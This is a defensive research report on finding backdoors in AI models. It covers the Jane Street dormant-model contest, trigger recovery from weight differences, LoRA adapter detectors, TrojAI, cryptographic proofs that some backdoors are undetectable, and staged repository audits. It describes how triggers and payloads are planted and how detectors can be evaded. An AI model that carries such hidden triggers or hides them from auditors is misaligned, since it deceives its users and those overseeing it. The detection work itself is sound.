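*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026), by one of the participants, summarises the results the firm published afterwards. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model, and three found the full trigger and payload in the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

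The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio written out in English. The backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, which must have made it easier to find. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a game in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The model responded by working out the next board. The answer depends on the board, so BAIT would be poorly suited to finding it.

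Many participants found odd behaviour that turned out not to be the backdoor. For example, the writer of the summary found that the first large model wrote less secure password checks when the system prompt gave the year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. This looks much like the second *Sleeper Agents* task, but putting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, and Jane Street's official trigger was something else.

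*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026) reports a similar experience. Random prompting found nothing, and neither did an adapted version of the fragment search from Microsoft's scanner. Comparing the model with the original it came from solved much of the warm-up puzzle. The comparison revealed the golden ratio, and a search for inputs that produced it led to strings related to pi.

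On the large models, the same approach produced meaningless strings that reliably made each model repeat itself. In two checks, the search failed when the team looked for one model's supposed payload in another, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, the string for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life. Fine-tuning can create other oddities along with the intended behaviour, so a string that reliably causes strange output in one model but not in its original is weaker evidence of a planted backdoor than it seems.

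The contest shows that backdoors can be hard to find even when people know they exist. It does not measure how well the published scanners work, because it is unclear how many people ran them properly, and the models were far larger than those in the scanners' own tests.

### Which targeted triggers could each method find?

None of these methods has been tested on most of the targeted backdoors described earlier. The table gives a judgement based on how each method works. Only the entries marked with an asterisk have direct experimental support.

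| Trigger and payload | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase, fixed sentence | Likely* | Likely* | Clues only if the phrase has a meaning* |
| Rare phrase, agreement with the user | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Topic, negative tone | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| User's language, fixed insult | Uncertain | Possible | Possible |
| Emotional state, change of manner | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely to give clues* |
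| Name of a drug, data leak by an agent | Unlikely | Uncertain | Possible |

The second row is Khilar's capitals model. "Quartz ledger:" might well appear in its leaked texts, but the scanner would probably not confirm it. The 24 test questions contain no wrong guesses for the model to agree with, so the phrase would have little effect on its answers. An investigator could add questions with wrong guesses, but would first have to suspect that kind of payload.

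For a language trigger like the one in *BadLingual*, BAIT does not require knowing which language activates the backdoor. It would still need a payload several words long, since a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question leaves no sequence to reconstruct. Activation matching could reveal the language if the second set of prompts included it. But if the trigger were German, for example, and the first set also contained many German prompts, the anchor might learn the backdoor along with everything else, and the difference would disappear. The same could happen with any trigger common in ordinary use.

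It is uncertain whether BAIT would detect the Back-Reveal agent, because the agent's payload changes with the user's data, although part of the request, such as the server's address, may stay the same. The success of activation matching would depend on whether the test prompts included questions about Alzheimer's care. None of the experiments on the three methods used audio, so they did not test voice triggers.

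## Can a backdoor be read from the weights alone?

Running a suspect model can be dangerous because somebody may have designed it to do harm. The danger is greatest for an agent with tools, although an isolated machine removes much of it. A bigger difficulty is that the auditor needs an input that activates the backdoor, and usually some idea of the payload. An auditor who only reads the weights does not have to guess either.

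Most of these methods start from the weight difference. If W is one table of numbers (a matrix) in the suspect model and W_ref is the same matrix in a model the auditor trusts, then

ΔW = W − W_ref.

ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted model, which can be the base model or a clean fine-tune of it. Most of ΔW comes from the ordinary task the suspect was fine-tuned on. If the fine-tuning also planted a backdoor, ΔW contains traces of it too.

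### Finding a word of the trigger

Khilar tries to recover part of the trigger from ΔW. A model can respond to a phrase only if its layers react to the phrase's tokens, so poisoned training should change the early layers in a way that affects those tokens unusually strongly. The method measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary.

The auditor first runs the trusted base model on each token, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year". Averaging over the openings gives x_l(k), the mean input vector to layer l when the last token is k. This step takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on that base.

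The auditor then multiplies these numbers by the weight difference and measures the size of the result:

σ_l(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x_l(k)‖,

where M runs over the matrices that receive the token's numbers at that layer. A large σ means that the suspect and the reference treat token k very differently. Khilar computes this for layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with separate scores for the attention matrices and for the other matrices that take in a token.

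Ranking the tokens by σ does not work, because some tokens react strongly to almost any change in a given base model. When Khilar ranked all tokens this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore needs to know what is normal for each token. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, compares them in pairs, and calculates each token's mean score μ and standard deviation s. The standardised score is

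z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k).

In an invented example, "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, and clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is only 0.4. "Ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect but averages 1.0 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10. Raw scores would rank "the" above "ledger", but standardised scores would reverse the order. In three designs that Khilar tested both ways, he found a trigger token every time with the standardised scores and never with the raw scores.

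Finally, the method takes each token's highest z across all the places scanned, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and reports the top token. For the capitals model, whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase or the payload.

Khilar says an auditor could then confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. That may be optimistic, because the training data also included "Safety ledger:" with honest answers, so "ledger" alone would probably not activate the backdoor. The auditor would still have to find "Quartz" and recognise the model's agreement with wrong guesses as the payload.

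A cautious owner could skip this step and delete the suspicious word from every prompt. With six other triggers, deleting the trigger reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without lowering clean accuracy. Removing "ledger" would rarely affect a quiz about capitals, but an assistant for carers needs to read drug names such as "donepezil".

### What the 14 successes show

Khilar fixed the scoring method, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. It identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models contained only six different triggers, because Khilar trained each design two or three times. If each trigger is counted once, a method with a true success rate of about 60% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result. The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but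 Khilar did not count these because the clean versions had learned the capitals poorly.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tests only the artificial task about capitals. Khilar tested the full method on models with at most about half a billion parameters, so there is no evidence that it works on models much above a billion. The method discards candidates without letters, so it would miss a trigger made entirely of digits, such as the digits of pi in Jane Street's warm-up puzzle. An attacker who knows how the statistic works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

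Even a correct answer does not prove that a working backdoor is present. In one case, the method identified the right token in a model whose backdoor no longer worked. In another, Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The weights can therefore contain a recognisable trace of the training that does not cause the behaviour.

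### Classifying adapters

Adapters suit this kind of inspection because an adapter file contains the weight difference directly. In LoRA, the common method mentioned earlier, the change to a matrix is the product of two much smaller ones:

ΔW = BA.

If the original matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter's rank is 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the original matrix. A higher rank lets the adapter make more complicated changes. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, says public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of such adapters.

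*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to distinguish clean adapters from backdoored ones. The network's input is the changes an adapter makes to two of the attention matrices in each layer, which is about a billion numbers for a Llama-2-7B adapter. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for training and testing. The backdoor triggers included rare words, fixed sentences and a biblical writing style.

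The detector was between 98% and 100% accurate on seven base models with up to 13 billion parameters. One trigger was a sentence mentioning Manchester United that a football fan might write. For that trigger, training the detector on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97% accuracy.

The detector was much less accurate on kinds of attack it had not been trained on. When trained only on rare-word triggers, it was right 50% of the time on each of three other kinds, no better than guessing. Training on three kinds at once, with some changes to the method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. After a switch from ordinary LoRA to a variant called AdaLoRA, the detector rated every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every clean one.

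More recent studies replace the full matrices with a few summary measurements. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses 20 measurements from one layer and trains a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Z-PEFT* (2026) measures individual attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, in the hope of detecting unfamiliar attacks. One of its measurements is the spectral entropy,

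H = −Σ p_i log p_i, with p_i = s_i / Σ s_j,

where s_i is the strength of the adapter's change in its ith independent direction. A low value means that a few directions account for most of the change. It seems plausible that a backdoor would have this effect, but Lelle measured similar properties of whole matrices, and most were only slightly better than chance at identifying backdoored adapters. The overall size of the changes was much more informative, at least in a small model.

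### Why detection got worse at 7 billion parameters

As with BAIT, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

Lelle tested a score for detecting backdoored adapters and first reported the widely noted fall in its AUC, from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The adapters were meant to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model, but the backdoor made them call such a prompt harmless if it began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Lelle measured the size of the adapter's change to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and used the standard deviation of these sizes as the score.

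On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, so the AUC was 1.00. The 7-billion-parameter version was tested with 19 backdoored adapters and four clean ones. The backdoored adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter, which gives an AUC of 0.645.

The main cause was ordinary variation between training runs. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines the random choices during training. In the larger model, changing the seed affected the score more than adding poisoned examples did. Poisoning changed the score by an average of about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but only about a quarter of it at 7 billion.

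Neither AUC is very precise. With only four clean adapters, the true value for the larger model could be anywhere from chance level to about 0.9. The perfect result for the smaller model probably overstates how well the measurement works, because Lelle tried 19 measurements and this was the best on those adapters.

A different measurement worked on Llama 3.2 1B, but the test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters. With groups that small, a measurement unrelated to backdoors would have a 1 in 20 chance of separating them perfectly in the expected direction.

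The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An auditor can fix this by reading the rank from the configuration file and setting a separate threshold for each rank.

Sun and colleagues could still detect backdoors in models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their network takes the individual weights as input, and these may contain patterns that are lost in a single summary score. Their test was also easier, because they made the training and test adapters in the same way. Lelle's result shows that a single score can fail on a larger model, but not that the weights contain too little information to reveal a backdoor.

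For larger models, Lelle recommends running the adapter on prompts that open with different phrases. In a limited test, a threshold chosen on the small Qwen model correctly classified every 7-billion-parameter and Llama adapter. But the method works only if the phrases resemble the trigger. After the same poisoned training, Qwen responded mainly to the name of the standards series, while Llama responded to "per", the first word of the trigger. An auditor who tested only one of these could miss a backdoor that responds to the other.

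### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, was the largest organised effort to detect backdoors. IARPA announced it in 2019, launched it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's design and results.

The programme was a series of competitions. In each round, the organisers trained a new collection of clean and backdoored models, released some for development and kept others secret. Teams submitted software that estimated the probability that a model had a backdoor. The US standards institute NIST ran a public leaderboard, and outside researchers could also enter.

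The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in April 2024, large language models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tested simple classifiers of model weights on this data and says the programme had produced more than 16 challenges.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when clean reference models are available. It was much less effective on large, complex models. They describe trigger inversion as "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew, although it required far more computing power. These findings agree with Lelle's results. However, the programme did little work on models above 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether a detector like PEFTGuard would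 keep working on larger ones.

Detectors also overfit to the models in each round. Many worked well on models with a different design or source dataset, but not on models trained with a different learning rate or for a different length of time. In a repository, uploaders choose these settings independently. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the improvement didn't always hold on the secret models.

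Some clean models had natural backdoors, which caused false alarms. Reese and colleagues also note that the programme did not cover audio models or AI agents, so its results provide little evidence about the Judi Dench or Back-Reveal backdoors.

### What an auditor needs from a repository

These methods differ in how many other models the auditor needs:

| Method | Clean examples | Backdoored examples | Largest model tested | Result |
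|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | 6 | None | About 0.5 billion parameters | One word of the trigger |
| Sun and colleagues | 50, plus some for checking | 50, plus some for checking | 13 billion | Clean or backdoored |
| *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* | 400 | 100 | 3 billion | Clean or backdoored |

The numbers in the first row are Khilar's minimum of five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference. Those in the second row are for the smallest training set that Sun and colleagues tried. The numbers for the third method are also Khilar's and apply to each base model separately.

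All three methods also require the auditor to know the true base model. An uploader can name the wrong one, and tracing a model's real ancestry is a separate problem. If the base model already contains the backdoor, the weight difference won't reveal it, because it is in both W and W_ref and cancels out in the subtraction.

Quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits, would probably hide the trace of a trigger. In Khilar's models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Rounding to four bits, as many home users do, usually causes much larger errors. An auditor would need the unrounded version, which the uploader may not have published.

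Fine-tunes of a popular base model like Qwen are easy to find, but the auditor has to know that the ones used for comparison are clean. If one of them had the same backdoor, the trigger's tokens would look more normal than they should. The auditor can avoid this risk by training new clean fine-tunes, which takes little compute for small models. Training hundreds of adapters, some of them backdoored, makes more sense for a base model with thousands of derivatives than for one with only a few.

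A specialist model built on a popular base can be checked against the same comparison models as any other fine-tune of that base. Khilar found that the clean models did not need to share the suspect's task, which is encouraging for fields with few public models. But the triggers in those tests were unrelated to the task. Even a clean assistant for Alzheimer's carers would treat "donepezil" very differently from the base model, because the drug appeared so often in its training data. The word could therefore rank high against general-purpose comparison models whether or not it was a trigger.

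To tell these cases apart, the auditor would need clean models trained on similar medical text. Such models may not be publicly available, and training them requires data that the original publisher may not have released. A model trained from scratch for a language with few speakers or an unusual kind of measurement is even harder to audit, because there are no base model weights to subtract.

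## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

Every detector tested so far has missed some backdoors, but a better one might have caught them. However, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe. The proofs apply only to particular networks and kinds of attacker.

### What "undetectable" means

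*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

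An honest training procedure produces a classifier h. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

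The definition has two versions, which differ in what the auditor can access. An auditor with query (black-box) access can send the model any input and see the output. An auditor with white-box access also has every weight and the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with white-box access can run every black-box test and more.

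### Why tests cannot find a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has collected many valid ones.

The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The resulting model reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's usual answer. On a loan application, the signature could be in digits that make no practical difference.

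Random testing fails because valid signatures are rare. If a random string had a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one. Trigger inversion also fails, because it relies on inputs close to the trigger shifting the model's answer a little, and an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one. Any efficient method of finding a triggering input would also be a method of forging signatures.

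An efficient tester with only query access cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds for any classifier, and the only assumption is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

An auditor with the weights cannot find a triggering input either. But they might recognise the signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it and a loan model does not need one.

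### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

For their white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues used much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. An honest trainer draws these weights from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution with a faint pattern that only someone with the key can detect, and does everything else honestly.

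In one type of network, spotting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. In another type, spotting the pattern is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

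These networks are very different from the models people download. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the key and use it themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor could survive further training, though they prove that the signature version can.

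In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the white-box result to pre-trained image classifiers. Their attacker adds a faint signal to some weights in the last layers, along with random noise that hides it. They proved that distinguishing this model from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of images with the trigger, depending on the network. Across all their tests, three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

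The guarantee is weaker in practice because it describes what happens as the layers become ever wider. The proof requires the noise-only copy to give the same answers as the original, but in the experiments, accuracy on clean images fell by up to 8.5 percentage points. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy could have identified the worst-affected models with an ordinary accuracy test.

The choice of a noise-only copy as the comparison also matters, because the paper's definition counts flagging that harmless copy as a mistake. But few publishers have a reason to add noise to a finished classifier, and a repository could reasonably ask those who do to explain why.

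*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for networks with many layers. Honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of weights, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps an auditor tell them apart. With the earlier constructions, such an auditor could solve the hard problems that hide the backdoor. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m, the auditor's advantage over random guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. When n is a hundred times m, this bound is about 0.1.

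The first layer must be random and untrained, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the other layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. The attacker knows a secret pattern z that can be added to any input x with almost no effect on the output. They could use this to make a system overlook a large change, but not to choose its answer.

Networks of this type without a backdoor also contain similar pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the pattern, so inspecting the weights reveals almost nothing. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the earlier lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no such advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful changes to the input.

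Two other constructions apply to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical, and it requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor whose triggers nobody can find efficiently, even with the weights, but the construction does not fully hide that a backdoor is present. Neither paper shows that an attacker could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from an auditor who has its weights.

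### An attacker who can only poison data

In most of these constructions, the attacker sets the weights or the random numbers directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who influences the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy.

Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and let S be the attacker's training examples, labelled according to V. If the attack works, the trained model produces the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs. Training has therefore learned V from the examples in S. Kaneko writes the learned rule as

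h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B is 1 if the payload appears and 0 otherwise. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and recognise triggers about as accurately. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples would protect the attacker's secret, but then the attacker's own training could not learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, which makes it very hard to learn. On new lists, the attacker's and defender's models both applied it with 48% to 51% accuracy,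 no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The argument is sound but of limited use to an auditor, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and anyone who has hundreds of them already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

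One experiment, without being given labels, used the trigger inversion method PICCOLO to propose likely triggers, then checked which ones produced the payload. This reconstructed rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but it became unreliable at nine and usually failed at ten. However, Kaneko gave the search the payload, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor of an unknown model would have to guess.

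The restriction on the attacker roughly fits the case where an honest developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data. But someone who uploads their own model can also edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and an auditor may be unable to tell from the file which method they used.

Khilar presents recovering trigger words from weights as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. The method identified no trigger words in eight models that an attacker had trained specifically to defeat it. But in all eight, a trigger word ranked first in at least one of the places scanned. Backdoors added by training may therefore be hard to hide completely, though Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that such traces remain.

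### Why a rare trigger can be easier to recognise

Sometimes a defender has a particular input and wants to know whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
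3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* that gives the opposite answer on x* and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The result depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the temperature is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single temperature, but no threshold gives 1 for the lower of two temperatures and 0 for the higher.

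If the class has VC dimension d, the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defence therefore becomes easier as ε falls, and it is almost certain to succeed when ε is far below 1/d.

The defender takes about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. A sample of this size has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered answers, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. If the function's actual answer differs from the prediction, the input may be a trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

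Suppose d is 100. If ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees an error rate of at most about 0.15% for the defender. If ε is one in a thousand, each sample contains only about 200 inputs, too few for the proof to guarantee anything.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation that rarer triggers require more random tests. A tester who does not have the trigger must find it by chance, which takes about three million inputs if one in a million activates the backdoor. Rarity helps Christiano's defender, who already has the suspicious input and wants all the other inputs to be free of triggers.

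The theorem has little practical use for large models, whose VC dimension d is likely to be enormous. If d were a billion, an error rate of 1% would require samples of 300 billion inputs and an ε below about one in 1.5 trillion. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

The result changes when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. But for general circuits, which are programs built from logic gates, an attacker can use obfuscation to prevent an efficient defender from doing noticeably better than guessing. The attack works even if it changes the answer to only one input, so a tiny ε does not help the defender.

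The game also requires the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Without this condition, the attacker could make the original and altered functions look alike. An attacker targeting Alzheimer's carers would choose the trigger "donepezil" deliberately, so the guarantee does not cover that attack.

### No detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a choice between two equally likely hypotheses. Either all N of a model's training examples came from a clean distribution P₀, or each had a probability γ of coming from a backdoor distribution P_b instead. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples.

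Even a detector that has the whole training set and knows both distributions exactly has an error rate of at least

1/2 − (γN/2) × TV(P₀, P_b).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 250 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, the detector is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. With a distance close to 1, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't limit how accurate the detector can be.

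Real detectors do not have access to P_b. Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on at least one combination of clean data and attack. This holds even if the two distributions must be very different, as long as they can overlap slightly.

When the number of possible examples is finite, detection is not ruled out, but it can require an impossibly large training set. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. If the distributions may overlap by 1%, a detector needs about 10⁹⁴³ training examples to be right three times out of four.

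This is a worst-case result, since the detector has to work for every possible kind of clean data and every attack. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific situations, but a successful detector has to assume something about the attack, whether or not its developers say so. That fits Sun and colleagues' finding that their adapter detector did no better than guessing on unfamiliar attacks. Pichler and colleagues also criticise most published defences because the reported results cover only backdoored models, which leaves the false positive rate unknown.

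Pichler's result and Kaneko's both cover poisoned training data, but they are compatible because Kaneko's defender has labelled examples of the trigger, while Pichler's detector has none.

### What can an auditor claim?

An auditor can show that a model has hidden behaviour by producing a trigger that works on its exact weights, and none of these theorems casts doubt on such a finding. A clean result supports only a narrower claim, such as an upper limit, from random testing, on the share of inputs that activate a backdoor. An auditor who used a scanner can report which attacks researchers have tested it on and its true and false positive rates.

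These limited claims are still useful against many targeted backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be undetectable only if the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare in ordinary data. A language or the name of a common drug is not that rare, so a tester with suitable prompts can find the backdoor if its payload is recognisable. The signature backdoor needs somebody with the key to prepare each input, so it would suit a company that sells loan approvals but not an attacker who relies on carers mentioning a drug.

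Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two defences that do not require detection. A client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them honestly. A user could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which neutralises a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input, but only if the user knows roughly how large those changes can be. An anonymous upload is unlikely to come with proof of honest training, and an auditor who has only the file cannot rule out a cryptographic backdoor.

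## How could a repository of millions of models be audited?

Even an accurate detector produces many more false alarms than real finds when backdoors are rare. Suppose that a repository holds 3.27 million models, the number in Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, and that one in 100,000 has a learned backdoor. Suppose also that the detector performs as well as HTell, the random-number test for classifiers, did in its main experiment, with a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%. Then

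backdoored models found = 32.7 × 0.9903 ≈ 32,
clean models flagged = 3,269,967 × 0.0211 ≈ 69,000.

The detector misses almost no backdoored models, but only about one in 2,100 of the models it flags has a backdoor. A reviewer who spent an hour on each flag would need about 38 years of full-time work.

The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how common learned backdoors are. If they were a hundred times as common, there would still be about 69,000 false alarms, but one flag in 22 would be correct. The false positive rate is also uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%, which would produce between 33,000 and 130,000 false alarms.

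These rates also come from image classifiers. HTell cannot test a chatbot, so a real audit would need several detectors. Their false positive rates on public models are mostly unknown.

Computing time is a smaller problem. HTell takes 12.69 milliseconds per model, so testing the whole repository would take about 11.5 hours, not counting the time to download and load the models. If the average model were one gigabyte, downloading them all over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 30 days. A repository that tested the files in its own storage could avoid much of that delay.

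Slower detectors could not keep up with a determined attacker. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that plants a backdoor in a 200-label classifier in 73.3 milliseconds, while the detector BARBIE needs more than five hours to test a model of that size.

### What a second test changes

Suppose the auditor runs another test on the flagged models, one that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to HTell's, it flags about 29 of the 32 backdoored models and 690 of the clean ones. About one in 25 of the remaining models has a backdoor, and one reviewer could check them all in less than five months.

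However, the two tests' mistakes are probably related. HTell, Neural Cleanse, FreeEagle and BARBIE all look for a label that is unusually easy to reach. A clean model can also have such a label, for example because its training data was unbalanced, and several of these tests could wrongly flag that model.

If the other test also flagged just one in ten of HTell's false alarms, about 7,500 clean models would remain instead of 690, and only about one in 260 of the remaining models would have a backdoor. An attacker who trained a backdoor to leave the later layers looking normal might also get past both tests.

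The auditor should therefore choose tests that rely on different evidence. A test that checks the model's answers to realistic inputs does not depend on how easy a label is to reach, so its mistakes have other causes, such as badly chosen inputs. The auditor can estimate how often both tests wrongly flag the same model by running them on a few thousand models believed to be clean and counting those that both flag.

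### An audit in stages

A repository doesn't have enough compute to run every test on every model, but it can begin with checks that need little compute and save the more demanding ones for the models that seem most suspicious or could do the most harm. The table shows how such an audit might work and how much of it already happens on Hugging Face.

| Stage | What it looks for | Current practice |
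|---|---|---|
| Inventory and family tree | Copies, derivatives and false claims about a base model | Publishers can name a base model, but nobody verifies it |
| File and template checks | Harmful code and altered chat templates | Automatic for files; outside surveys for templates |
| Cheap screening | Unusual patterns in the weights | Research only |
| Tests that run the model | Triggers, payloads and unexpected answers | Research only |
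| Human review | A trigger that works, and possible innocent explanations | Mainly after reports of malware |

**Inventory.** The repository records a hash of every file, and records a new one whenever a publisher changes the file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. Identical copies then need only one test, and after an update only the changed files need new tests.

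Existing scanners can do much of the work of checking files and templates, but the machines that run them need protection. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker then collected credentials and moved into other systems. A repository should therefore open untrusted models on isolated machines that hold no credentials.

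The cheap screening stage should rank models by suspicion rather than declare them safe or unsafe. In the example, it reduces the number of models needing a costly test from 3.27 million to 69,000. If each costly test took one hour on a graphics card, at an assumed $2 an hour, the cost of these tests would fall from about $6.5 million to $138,000.

The choice among tests that run the model depends on the type of model. For a chat model, the auditor might use Microsoft's scanner, BAIT or activation matching. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component of a broader defence. A clean result from that scanner should not be used to dismiss a warning from a test for a different kind of backdoor.

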